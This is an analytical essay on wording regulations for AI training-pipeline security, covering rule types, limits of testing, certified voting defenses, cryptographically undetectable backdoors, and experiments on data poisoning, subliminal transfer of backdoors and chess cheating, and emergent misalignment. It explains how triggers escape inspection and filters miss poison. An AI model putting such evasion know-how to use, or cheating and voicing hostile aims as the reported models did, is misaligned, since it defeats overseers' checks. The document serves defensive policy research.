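Healey (2023), in *Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?*, imagines a financial firm that has to deal with cyber incidents "in a timely manner". The firm contains an incident in eight hours and considers that fast, but the regulator expected better and fines it. The clinic's supplier could face the same problem if it searched its fine-tuning data with a good filter in January and an inspector decided in June that "resilient" had required more. One chief information security officer told Healey that companies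 may not want specific rules but their security chiefs do, because these give them an objective measure of success.

Uncertainty can also delay improvements. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) cites the economist Kip Viscusi's argument that when a goal is vague, firms may wait for an inspector to penalise them before improving anything. The article summarises a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies, where some participants said that small firms in particular may prefer a regulator to tell them exactly what to do.

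Regulators can respond by publishing optional codes of practice, although companies and inspectors sometimes come to treat these as binding. They can also prescribe a design but add an equivalency clause, which accepts an alternative that performs as well. The draft standard prEN 18282 has a similar provision for techniques that are not reasonably attainable. But a company can prove that its alternative performs as well only if somebody can measure performance.

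### Results that an inspector can measure

Performance-based regulation specifies a result and lets the company choose the method. Coglianese and colleagues illustrate a loose and a tight version with plants growing beside a railway. The loose version, which corresponds to a property requirement, requires the railway to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view. The tight version, which corresponds to an outcome requirement, requires the railway to keep them at least three feet from the track.

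Both versions let companies look for the cheapest method and adapt to new hazards without waiting for regulators to amend the rule. If the clinic's supplier has to keep the attack success rate below 1%, it can adopt a better filter as soon as somebody publishes one. If the regulator had prescribed the old filter, the supplier would have to keep running it.

This flexibility is useful only if the regulator can specify, measure and monitor the result. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns that the approach can work badly when the regulator can't do this. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions with a sensor. For rare disasters, the inspector has to rely on a prediction, usually from a computer model that covers only some of the possible scenarios. A participant in the workshop feared that this would lead to "legitimate self-delusion", in which companies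 interpret their own models too favourably.

Testing for backdoors has the same difficulty, because results for an inspector's invented triggers only predict how the defences would handle a real attacker's.

Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, describes several pitfalls in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). Performance standards do not prevent conflict and litigation, and they leave room for fraud, as when Volkswagen evaded US emissions limits. Companies may also "teach to the test", satisfying the measurement at the expense of its purpose. The clinic's supplier could do this by tuning its filter to the phrases that inspectors usually plant.

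The fourth pitfall is tunnel vision, where a regulator measures one goal and companies sacrifice another. When US regulators required child-resistant medicine containers, adults struggled to open them and some left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning children. Years later, regulators also required that adults be able to open the containers. The chatbot's supplier could similarly reach an attack success rate of zero by making the model refuse every question. A rule would need a second measure, such as the share of ordinary questions the chatbot answers correctly.

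There is little evidence on how often these problems outweigh the benefits. Coglianese and colleagues searched the literature and asked other researchers, but found no systematic study comparing performance standards with other forms of regulation. In 2017 Coglianese still described the case for performance standards as largely theoretical.

### Specific rules that set goals

Whether a rule is specific or general is a separate question from whether it gives a list or states a goal. Healey shows this by comparing two US cybersecurity rules. A Department of Defense rule requires companies to correct system flaws in a timely manner. A rule for pipeline operators, since replaced by the government, required them to install critical patches within 15 days if the flaw was in a government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit, and all other patches within 30 days.

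Healey classifies the pipeline rule as far more performance-based than the Department of Defense rule because the pipeline rule sets a specific, measurable outcome, even though the Department of Defense rule looks more like a goal. The government replaced the pipeline rule after critics called for more performance-based regulation, but according to Healey, they wanted broader rules about management or principles.

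Healey uses a grid from Coglianese's work that separates ends from means and specific requirements from general ones. The clinic's requirements fit into the grid as follows.

| | Specific | General |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Keep the attack success rate below 1% (outcome requirement) | Keep planted behaviour out of the model (property requirement) |
| Means | Hash every file on arrival (prescribed control) | Write and review a threat model (process requirement) |

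Any of these types of rule can name specific attacks. For example, a regulator could cap the success rate of label flipping or require the threat model to discuss it. Naming attacks narrows what a requirement covers, whether it sets a goal or prescribes a method.

Healey's classification of the patching rule as performance-based is debatable. Healey defines performance-based rules as those that set the outcomes that ultimately concern the regulator, but installing a patch is only a step towards preventing break-ins. The patching deadline could equally count as a rule that requires a specific means. Matching hashes are likewise only a step towards a safe chatbot.

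Under the pipeline rule, officials could also add a flaw to the catalogue without amending the deadline, so the list can change faster than the rule that uses it. An AI regulator could refer to a catalogue of poisoning techniques in the same way. Healey objects that the catalogue and severity scores replace the company's own judgement, so a company that meets every deadline may have no resources left for more serious risks. Poisoning is also harder to regulate this way because the patching rule applies once a patch is available, and a new poisoning technique may have no remedy to install.

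### Rules about planning

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare regulators' costs to argue that a regulator can require companies to plan when it can neither measure the result nor prescribe a method that suits every company. When companies are alike and their technology is stable, a regulator can find a good method and prescribe it. When results are cheap to measure, it can set a performance standard. When neither condition holds, it has reason to make companies do the planning, because they usually understand their own operations better than it does.

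US meat inspectors, for example, traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required processors to identify the hazards at each stage, set limits at the points where they could control those hazards, and record what they did when something exceeded a limit. Poisoned training data pose a similar problem, since examining the finished model may not reveal them.

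Coglianese and Crum extend the argument to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI systems vary and change too much for a fixed set of rules, and that the harmful outputs are often too numerous or hard to define for a regulator to measure. Developers also tend to know more than regulators. Coglianese and Crum therefore want to make companies identify risks, test for them, act on the results and repeat the process as the system changes. The "leash" in their title means this continuing supervision, and the "guardrail" means a fixed limit.

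A narrow prohibition can fail even when developers follow it. For example, a regulator might ban them from using race as a variable, but a model could still learn to discriminate by race using postcodes. A closed list of attacks has the same weakness.

Coglianese and Crum accept specific rules where a problem and its remedy are clear. For instance, they would allow the same test for an AI-assisted car brake as for any other brake. They object to relying mainly on fixed rules for general-purpose models, whose uses vary much more.

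Companies may write safety plans without carrying them out. Coglianese and Lazer explain why with a model of a company's incentives. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the clinic's supplier spends €20,000 on a threat model and finds that the best defence would cost €200,000 but save the company only €50,000. The defence would lose the company €150,000, even if patients gained much more. If the expected penalty is €100,000 for having no plan and zero for ignoring one, the company will write the plan but ignore it. It will carry out the plan only if the expected penalty for ignoring it exceeds €150,000.

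Requiring companies to plan can be enough when planning reveals savings. Massachusetts requires companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not make them carry out the plans, on the theory that many will find it profitable to do so. We have less reason to expect AI companies to find it profitable to prevent poisoning attacks, because much of the harm may fall on users.

Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that companies may "go through the motions". They propose that regulators or third parties audit the companies, with access to information about how they trained and operate their models. They cite evidence that planning rules reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. But in those fields, researchers could measure emissions or count illnesses. A backdoor that nobody has triggered has caused no harm to measure, so an audit may not show whether the plan worked.

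### How much detail, and when

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends changing the level of detail in regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) as knowledge improves. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can become outdated quickly and encourage companies to complete the listed items without thinking about anything else. Principles last longer and can work before anyone knows which precautions are adequate. But they cost more to enforce, and they shift some of the responsibility to the companies, which can leave nobody clearly accountable.

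Schuett and colleagues would therefore start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties supervise developers closely, and urgently build regulators' expertise. They expect the approach to become more rule-based over time. Regulators can choose between rules and principles separately for each requirement, so they could prescribe access controls for stored weights while letting developers choose their defences against poisoning.

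Healey's article partly answers the box-ticking objection. Checklists help people with repetitive, complex tasks. General principles may also lead companies to write checklists anyway, though these will at least be their own. If the clinic's supplier has to hash files on every delivery, a checklist makes the supplier less likely to forget one. The objection is stronger for threat modelling, where the purpose is to notice things that nobody has listed.

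The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if these are contested. Two of the assumptions, that the risks are poorly understood and that many safety practices are still new, fit poisoning well. Another is that developers can handle uncertainty about what the law requires. A frontier laboratory with a large legal department probably can, but the small company behind the clinic's chatbot may not be able to.

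The most doubtful assumption for training pipelines is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. To judge whether a data filter is adequate, an inspector needs to know which attacks it should stop and how well other filters perform. Someone writing a detailed rule for filters would need the same knowledge. Participants in the workshop similarly said that a good performance standard and a good prescriptive one may require almost the same information. If experts are scarce, it may be better for a few of them to write one detailed document than for every inspector to judge alone.

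Later writers disagree about how regulation should develop. Schuett and colleagues expect more rules as knowledge improves, while Coglianese and Crum think required management will always be necessary because the risks keep changing. Tamponi and colleagues criticize the AI Act's robustness provisions as too vague to test, which is a reason not to delay adding detail. The draft prEN 18282 expands a short general duty, partly following the path Schuett and colleagues describe, but it also keeps a duty to identify threats, as Coglianese and Crum would want.

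People in these debates use the word "principles" inconsistently. Schuett and colleagues note that other scholars have applied the labels "performance-based" and "management-based" to the same broad approach, while Healey places the two in opposite corners of a grid. Evidence that one kind of flexible rule works may therefore be of little use in judging another.

### Predictions for training pipelines

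The theories predict that rules worded as closed lists of techniques will be the first to miss new attacks, while rules that state general properties or broad classes will cover most of them. This prediction is wrong if the attacks discovered in 2025 and 2026 turn out to be minor variants of techniques that rules could already have named. Even if it is right, Kaplow's argument implies that lists are worthwhile for attacks that recur, so the share of attacks that are really new matters as much as the number published.

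The theory predicts that inspectors will agree more often about records and prescribed controls than about whether a system is "resilient". Agreement about measured outcomes should fall in between, though even exact scores may not carry over to real attackers. Coglianese's account of teaching to the test suggests that defences will do well against familiar triggers and worse against adaptive attacks. If defences that pass standard tests also withstand attackers who know how those defences work, poisoning is easier to measure than his argument implies.

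Process requirements should adapt quickly to new attacks, since a company can revise its threat model without waiting for a regulator. But complete paperwork should be only a weak sign that a system resists attacks, unless somebody audits the work and penalises companies that ignore their plans. If companies with better documents consistently did better in independent attack tests, that would count against the paperwork objection.

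Schuett and colleagues' proposal implies that detailed rules will become more useful as defences mature. This will happen only if some defences last long enough for regulators to write them into rules. If new attacks keep defeating each defence before it becomes established practice, detailed rules will go out of date as fast as regulators can add them, and Coglianese and Crum's case for permanent process requirements will be stronger.

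## What mathematics says can and cannot be checked

### Precise properties and the attacker's powers

The claim that a system resists tampering is neither true nor false until someone specifies a threat model, which states what the attacker can change. No system resists an attacker who can replace the finished weights, because that attacker can produce any behaviour, and every system resists an attacker who can change nothing. The threat model has to fall between these extremes. If two inspectors disagree about whether a system is "resilient", they may be answering a question that doesn't specify one.

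For the clinic's chatbot, let *D* be the 20,000 question-and-answer pairs that an honest contractor would have delivered. Let $\mathcal{A}_k(D)$ be the set of all datasets that an attacker could make from *D* by adding or removing at most *k* pairs, and let *X* be the set of all questions that anyone could ask. $F_{D'}$ is the model that the company's training procedure produces from a dataset *D′*, and *B* is again the set of forbidden responses. The property is then:

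$$\forall D' \in \mathcal{A}_k(D),\ \forall x \in X:\quad F_{D'}(x) \notin B$$

In words, whichever permitted changes the attacker makes, and whatever anyone then asks, the model never gives a forbidden response.

This property names no attack technique, but it limits the attacker to adding pairs, removing pairs and choosing questions. It covers any technique that needs only these powers. It does not cover an attack on the base model, the training code or the random numbers, because the formula treats the training procedure *F* as fixed. Someone who drafts a precise property therefore still has to predict which parts of the pipeline an attacker can reach. That is probably easier than predicting techniques, but the prediction can still go out of date. In their survey of models that handle several kinds of data, Li and colleagues describe attacks in which an image and a text each look harmless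 but trigger harmful behaviour together. A property written for text pairs would need rewriting once the chatbot accepted photographs of rashes.

The AI Act does not specify *k* or the permitted changes. Nolte and colleagues explain that Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. A benchmark for poisoning would have to specify both *k* and the permitted changes.

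A test covers far less than the formula. It uses only the dataset that arrived and checks the model's responses to *n* chosen questions. An attacker could remove ten pairs from 20,000 in about 3 × 10³⁶ ways, and that count excludes any text the attacker might write.

### What a passed test shows

Suppose an inspector draws *n* requests independently and at random from a pool of ordinary requests, and the model handles all of them properly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The inspector can reject any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%, and the limit is:

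$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes 1,000 trials without a failure, an inspector can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At the same confidence level, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. The trials have to be independent, so a hundred rewordings of each of ten questions do not count as 1,000 trials.

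The wording of a threshold also matters. The example clause earlier required an attack success rate below 1% on 1,000 test requests. A model that failed nine times would score 0.9% and pass, although its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.6%.

These figures apply only to requests drawn the same way as the test requests, and attackers choose theirs deliberately. Suppose a backdoor responds to a phrase that appears in one ordinary request in ten million. The chance that 1,000 test requests include it is one in 10,000, so the model will almost certainly pass. The inspector's bound of 0.3% is correct for ordinary users, who will almost never see a failure, but an attacker who types the phrase every time will see a failure rate of 100%.

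An inspector cannot keep up with the attacker by running more tests. The inspector would need about 30 million requests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger phrase once, and the attacker can easily choose a rarer phrase. Six words picked at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10²⁴ possible phrases.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the supplier also sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which changes a few minor digits of the requested amount so that the classifier always approves the loan. The accuracy check is sound, but it doesn't measure whether applicants can get loans approved this way.

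### Guarantees from voting

Certified robustness replaces the sample with a proof. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first such guarantee against general poisoning, meaning any insertion or deletion of a limited number of training examples. The method splits the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each, and gives the answer most models choose. A fixed formula assigns each example to a slice by its content, as *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes, so adding one example cannot move the others to different slices.

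A poisoned example that an attacker inserts lands in one slice and reaches one model, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the leading answer has *N*₁ votes and the runner-up has *N*₂, then *k* inserted examples cannot change the result as long as

$$N_1 - N_2 > 2k$$

The proof makes no assumption about what the poisoned examples contain.

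In an experiment described in the next section, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The leading answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes to withstand 250 inserted documents. That takes at least 501 separately trained models, even if they always agree. If 80% choose the leading answer and 20% the runner-up, it takes 835 models, and if they split 60 to 40, it takes 2,505. Rewriting an existing document counts as one deletion and one insertion, which may affect two slices, so withstanding 250 rewritten documents takes at least 1,001 models.

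Training 501 models of the same size can take little more computation than training one, because the slices add up to the original dataset. But each model learns from only about 0.2% of the data. If a language model's 11 trillion training tokens were split this way, each of the 501 models would get about 22 billion, and all of them would have to run to answer a question. The clinic's dataset would give each model about 40 pairs. If those models also started from the same base model, as they probably would, poison in the base model could affect all of them, and the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data.

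Voting provides more protection when each voter can learn from less data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they could do so against only nine, because photographs are harder than digits to learn from a small part of the data.

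This trade-off may limit other methods too. If a model needs at least 100 pairs to answer a question reliably, 20,000 pairs support at most 200 voting models. If they all agree, the vote can withstand 99 inserted pairs. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture*, voting among the most data-efficient models comes within a constant factor of the best protection that any defence can offer. If the conjecture is true, better certificates can reduce the trade-off but not remove it. For example, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees from the same data by using each example in several overlapping groups.

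The guarantee rules out only that poisoning changed the answer, so the answer can still be unsafe. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers backdoors only if the trigger would fail on a model trained on clean data. If an odd phrase already makes a chatbot trained on clean data recommend a dangerous dose, the voting models may agree on that dose.

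Voting also suits classifiers better than chatbots. Five hundred chatbots will rarely write the same paragraph, so they would have to vote on one token at a time. The guarantee would then cover the whole paragraph only if every token won by a large enough margin.

For an inspector, a certificate of this kind has an important advantage over a test, because the system can count the votes on each real question as it arrives, including questions an attacker has chosen. When the lead is too small, the system can pass the question to a pharmacist. The inspector has to check that the company separated the slices properly and that the system counts votes correctly, and neither check requires guessing a trigger. The inspector still has to accept the company's value of *k*.

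### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The attacker in the loan example is stronger than the one voting guards against, because the supplier trains the model and hands over only the result. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient procedure will detect. "Efficient" here means running in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

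One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but not forge one. The supplier adds a signature check to the classifier and treats part of every input, such as the minor digits of a loan application, as a possible signature of the rest. The check overrides the classifier's decision if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

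Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature. An inspector who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and tampered classifiers differ. Even an inspector who has the weights cannot efficiently find such an input, although they might notice the part of the classifier that checks signatures. Collecting examples of doctored applications doesn't help either, since a signature on one application is useless for another.

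Another construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who can read all of the network's weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer is made of random numbers that training doesn't change. An honest supplier draws these numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). A dishonest supplier draws them from a distribution that looks the same to anyone who doesn't know a secret direction hidden in it. Adding this secret to an input flips the sign of every feature the first layer computes, which reverses the network's decision. The supplier otherwise runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, so the inspector can't detect the fraud. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one, because anyone who compares a doctored input with the original can work out the secret.

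Goldwasser and colleagues call the second construction, which applies to small classifiers with one hidden layer, a proof of concept. Developers of language models train all the layers by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce errors. Whether a backdoor of this kind could survive that training is an open question. A buyer cannot rely on further training to remove the signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, making it modestly larger, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

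A regulator cannot write a test that only queries a model and catches every backdoor a supplier might plant. For some kinds of model, a test that also reads the weights could still miss some. Most attackers use much cruder methods, so these limits do not mean that real backdoors usually escape detection.

A company can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input many times and averages the model's outputs. Small changes to the input then have little effect, even if they contain a backdoor key. But the method works only if an attacker's changes stay within a limit, which belongs on the list of the attacker's powers. An attacker who knows the noise level can make changes that exceed the limit.

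### Whether the assumptions still hold

Each of these constructions relies on an unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. AI systems settled several old questions in theoretical computer science in 2026, so assumptions from 2022 are worth rechecking.

The signature backdoor requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They can exist only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. That question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists. Individual signature schemes can fail. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic used one of its models to develop an improved attack on a scheme called HAWK. But the backdoor works with essentially any signature scheme, so an attacker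 could switch to another.

A reliable way to detect the backdoor in the random layer would be a breakthrough in cryptanalysis. The backdoor depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and its hidden distribution comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes how this problem connects to ordinary learning with errors (LWE), a common basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Anyone who could solve the continuous problem efficiently could also solve LWE. *Beyond LWE* (2026) restates Oded Regev's theorem that an efficient method for LWE would give an efficient quantum method for the hardest cases of certain lattice problems.

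Two possible quantum attacks raised concerns about lattice cryptography in 2026. In August, researchers worried for about a week about a possible fast quantum attack on the dihedral coset problem, which is related to lattice problems. That attack "looks like it's busted", according to the notes to Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), a podcast interview with a lattice cryptographer. In November, Anthropic announced that an internal model had found a new quantum attack, which exploits the algebraic structure of the lattices behind some current encryption standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, reports no improved attack on unstructured lattices, even by quantum computer, and no improved attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The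 backdoor relies on the hardness of arbitrary lattices, so the new attack does not apply to it. The attack is also impractical against the new standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even their weakest settings.

Some of the year's results point the other way. AI-assisted proofs in August showed that finding a lattice point close to a given target is NP-hard even if the answer may be almost √*n* times as far away as the nearest point, where *n* is the number of dimensions. Cryptographers rely on related problems with looser factors, such as *n* or *n*¹·⁵, so the proofs do not cover their systems. Peikert still takes the proofs as informal grounds for confidence, because the best efficient algorithms achieve only factors that grow exponentially with *n*.

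In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other hardness results. Its algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. The backdoor results depend only on the absence of polynomial-time methods, so the algorithm does not contradict them. It also has no practical effect for now. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

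Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version of the random-layer backdoor for ReLU networks, a more common design. Its security depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a group of mutually connected points in a large random network and others try to find it. In a network of a million points, exhaustive search could in principle find a group of a little over 40. The known efficient algorithms need the group's size to be proportional to the square root of the number of points, which here is 1,000. In *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, Kunisky and Mao (2026) found faster ways to detect groups of about a third of the square root, or some 330 points here. For groups that grow more slowly than the square root, they report that decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm. As of late 2026, then,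 no one has proved or broken the assumptions behind any of these backdoors.

### What poisoned data alone can hide

An outsider or contractor who can only contribute training data has fewer options than a supplier who builds the model. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only contribute data generally cannot use cryptography to hide the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor.

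In this argument, planting a backdoor means teaching the model a rule for recognising the trigger. The poisoned dataset contains examples with and without the trigger, and the model has to learn the difference from the attacker's labels. If the training succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger just as well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too.

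Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. A harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacker's models memorised many of their training examples, but both sides' models did no better than guessing on new lists.

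The proof assumes that the rule enters the model only through labels, so it excludes attackers who edit weights, tamper with the random numbers or tailor the training inputs to a secret key. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an inspector usually lacks. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained examples by running Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked as well as knowing the rule when the trigger was one phrase or a pair of phrases, but when the trigger required ten phrases together, most runs failed to reconstruct the rule even with 10,000 examples. Poisoned data can still hide a backdoor from an inspector because examples of the trigger are hard to find.

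Drafters have a reason to separate data poisoning from model poisoning, as the AI Act does, because efficient inspection of the finished model cannot detect some forms of model poisoning. A rule against those forms has to control who builds the model and how.

### Checking records

A record can be much easier to verify than a behaviour. The inspector can compare the hash of the clinic's dataset with the contractor's without a sample of questions or a theory of how someone might have altered the file in transit. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same hash with a good hash function. The check covers two existing files, whereas the property at the start of this section covers every dataset an attacker could have made and every question anyone could ask. But a matching hash does not show whether somebody poisoned the pairs before the contractor hashed them.

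The undetectable signature backdoor requires only that one-way functions exist, and a hash function that resists forgery is itself a one-way function. An inspector who trusts hash checks must therefore also accept the assumption behind the backdoor.

Records can cover the training run as well as the data. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways a supplier could prove that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because tampering with them is enough to plant the hidden backdoor in the random layer. The buyer could supply the numbers, the supplier could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided that at least one was honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof helps only when the buyer can specify the whole procedure, which a clinic that hires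 a supplier for its expertise cannot do.

Good records can make a behavioural guarantee much easier to achieve. Suppose 40 employees of the contractor each wrote 500 of the clinic's pairs, and one of them is dishonest. If the company splits the data by content, that person's 500 pairs can reach 500 of the voting models, and the answer is safe only with a lead of more than 1,000 votes. If the company instead trains a separate model on each employee's pairs, the dishonest employee controls one vote out of 40, and a lead of three is enough. Each model also gets 500 pairs to learn from. This guarantee depends on the contractor's record of who wrote what, and it fails if one person can sign in under 20 names.

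## New attacks on training pipelines, set against the rules

Proofs describe the worst an attacker could do, while experiments from 2025 and 2026 show what particular training data did to particular models. Four of these experiments bear directly on how to word a rule. For each one, a drafter would want to know whether the attack belongs to a class that the rules name, whether the usual controls would stop it, whether it would breach a property requirement, and whether anyone would notice.

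The relevant class of attack is data poisoning, which under ETSI's definition requires "malicious data". The usual controls are threat modelling, records of where the data came from, and sanitisation. ETSI makes sanitisation binding in provision 5.2.1-4.1 and defines it as cleaning and validating data "to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content".

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

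Researchers used to describe poison in pre-training data as a percentage, which made large models look safer because 0.1% of a larger collection is more text than most attackers could plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether larger models actually take more poisoned documents to attack. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more data. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. An attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise.

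The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

The pattern held for other behaviours. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's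 success.

These experiments don't show that 250 documents could corrupt a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a more complicated one might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning and feedback training that usually follow pre-training. When they continued pre-training on clean data, the German backdoor slowly weakened.

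Any rule that names data poisoning covers this attack, since the documents are plainly malicious. A filter for strange text might catch gibberish but would be less likely to catch poison written in fluent sentences. Checking a sample by hand would be close to useless. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and at that length the largest model's 260 billion training tokens would fill about 155 million documents. An inspector who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

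ETSI's records of web addresses and dates would help only after someone reported a poisoned page. The attack would breach a property requirement such as the general duty in Article 15(5), because an outsider has changed the system's outputs. But the breach would stay hidden until someone typed the trigger. In the German experiment, even phrases that resembled the trigger did not set off the backdoor.

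### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a trait from its teacher even when the answers have nothing to do with that trait. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may name cats far more often than before.

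The effect has limits. A preference for owls passed between models built from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a model from the Qwen family. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small adapter and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The effect first grew and then shrank as they made the adapter larger, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that preceded the question. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when these instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left them out, compared with 9% before fine-tuning.

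Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour, but later results make it harder to dismiss. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) transmitted a trait when they trained all the weights, although in most runs it disappeared as training continued. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used number lists to transmit a backdoor. Their teacher model answered in French when a request contained a female name. The student model's fine-tuning data contained no names or French, yet it answered in French to 23.5% of requests with female names and to none with male names.

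In the same work, a teacher model that cheated at a computer chess task passed on the habit through numbers. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before fine-tuning. But this student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. A company that buys a dataset of finished answers would not normally receive these probabilities.

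ETSI's phrase "malicious data" is hard to apply to these cases because a list of numbers contains nothing malicious. If a contractor deliberately built a cheating teacher and sold its number lists, an inspector could still call the lists malicious because of their purpose. The sanitisation duty would then apply, but there would be no malicious content to remove. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students acquired a teacher's preference for unsafe actions even though the researchers had filtered the training records by keyword and checked them with a language model. Checking examples one at a time could miss a pattern spread across the dataset.

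The same thing can happen by accident if a company distils a model without knowing that the teacher has an unwanted behaviour. ETSI's definition of data poisoning does not cover this case, because it treats poisoning as a kind of attack and nobody has attempted one. ETSI's wording follows ordinary usage in research. Li and colleagues' survey of models that handle several kinds of data also describes data poisoning as injecting malicious samples, and it assumes an attacker with access to the training set.

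Good records might protect a developer better than a filter. If the effect mostly needs a shared base model, a developer can look up which model wrote a dataset and test that model before using its answers. ETSI recommends documenting the sources of fine-tuning data, but doesn't specify that developers should record which model generated it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), which reports experiments with a harmless stand-in for a backdoor, also favours controls during training. It concludes that the most dangerous way of transmitting a trait escapes the audits a company would normally run on a finished model.

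### Broad misbehaviour without an attacker

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The training examples contained no such statements. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

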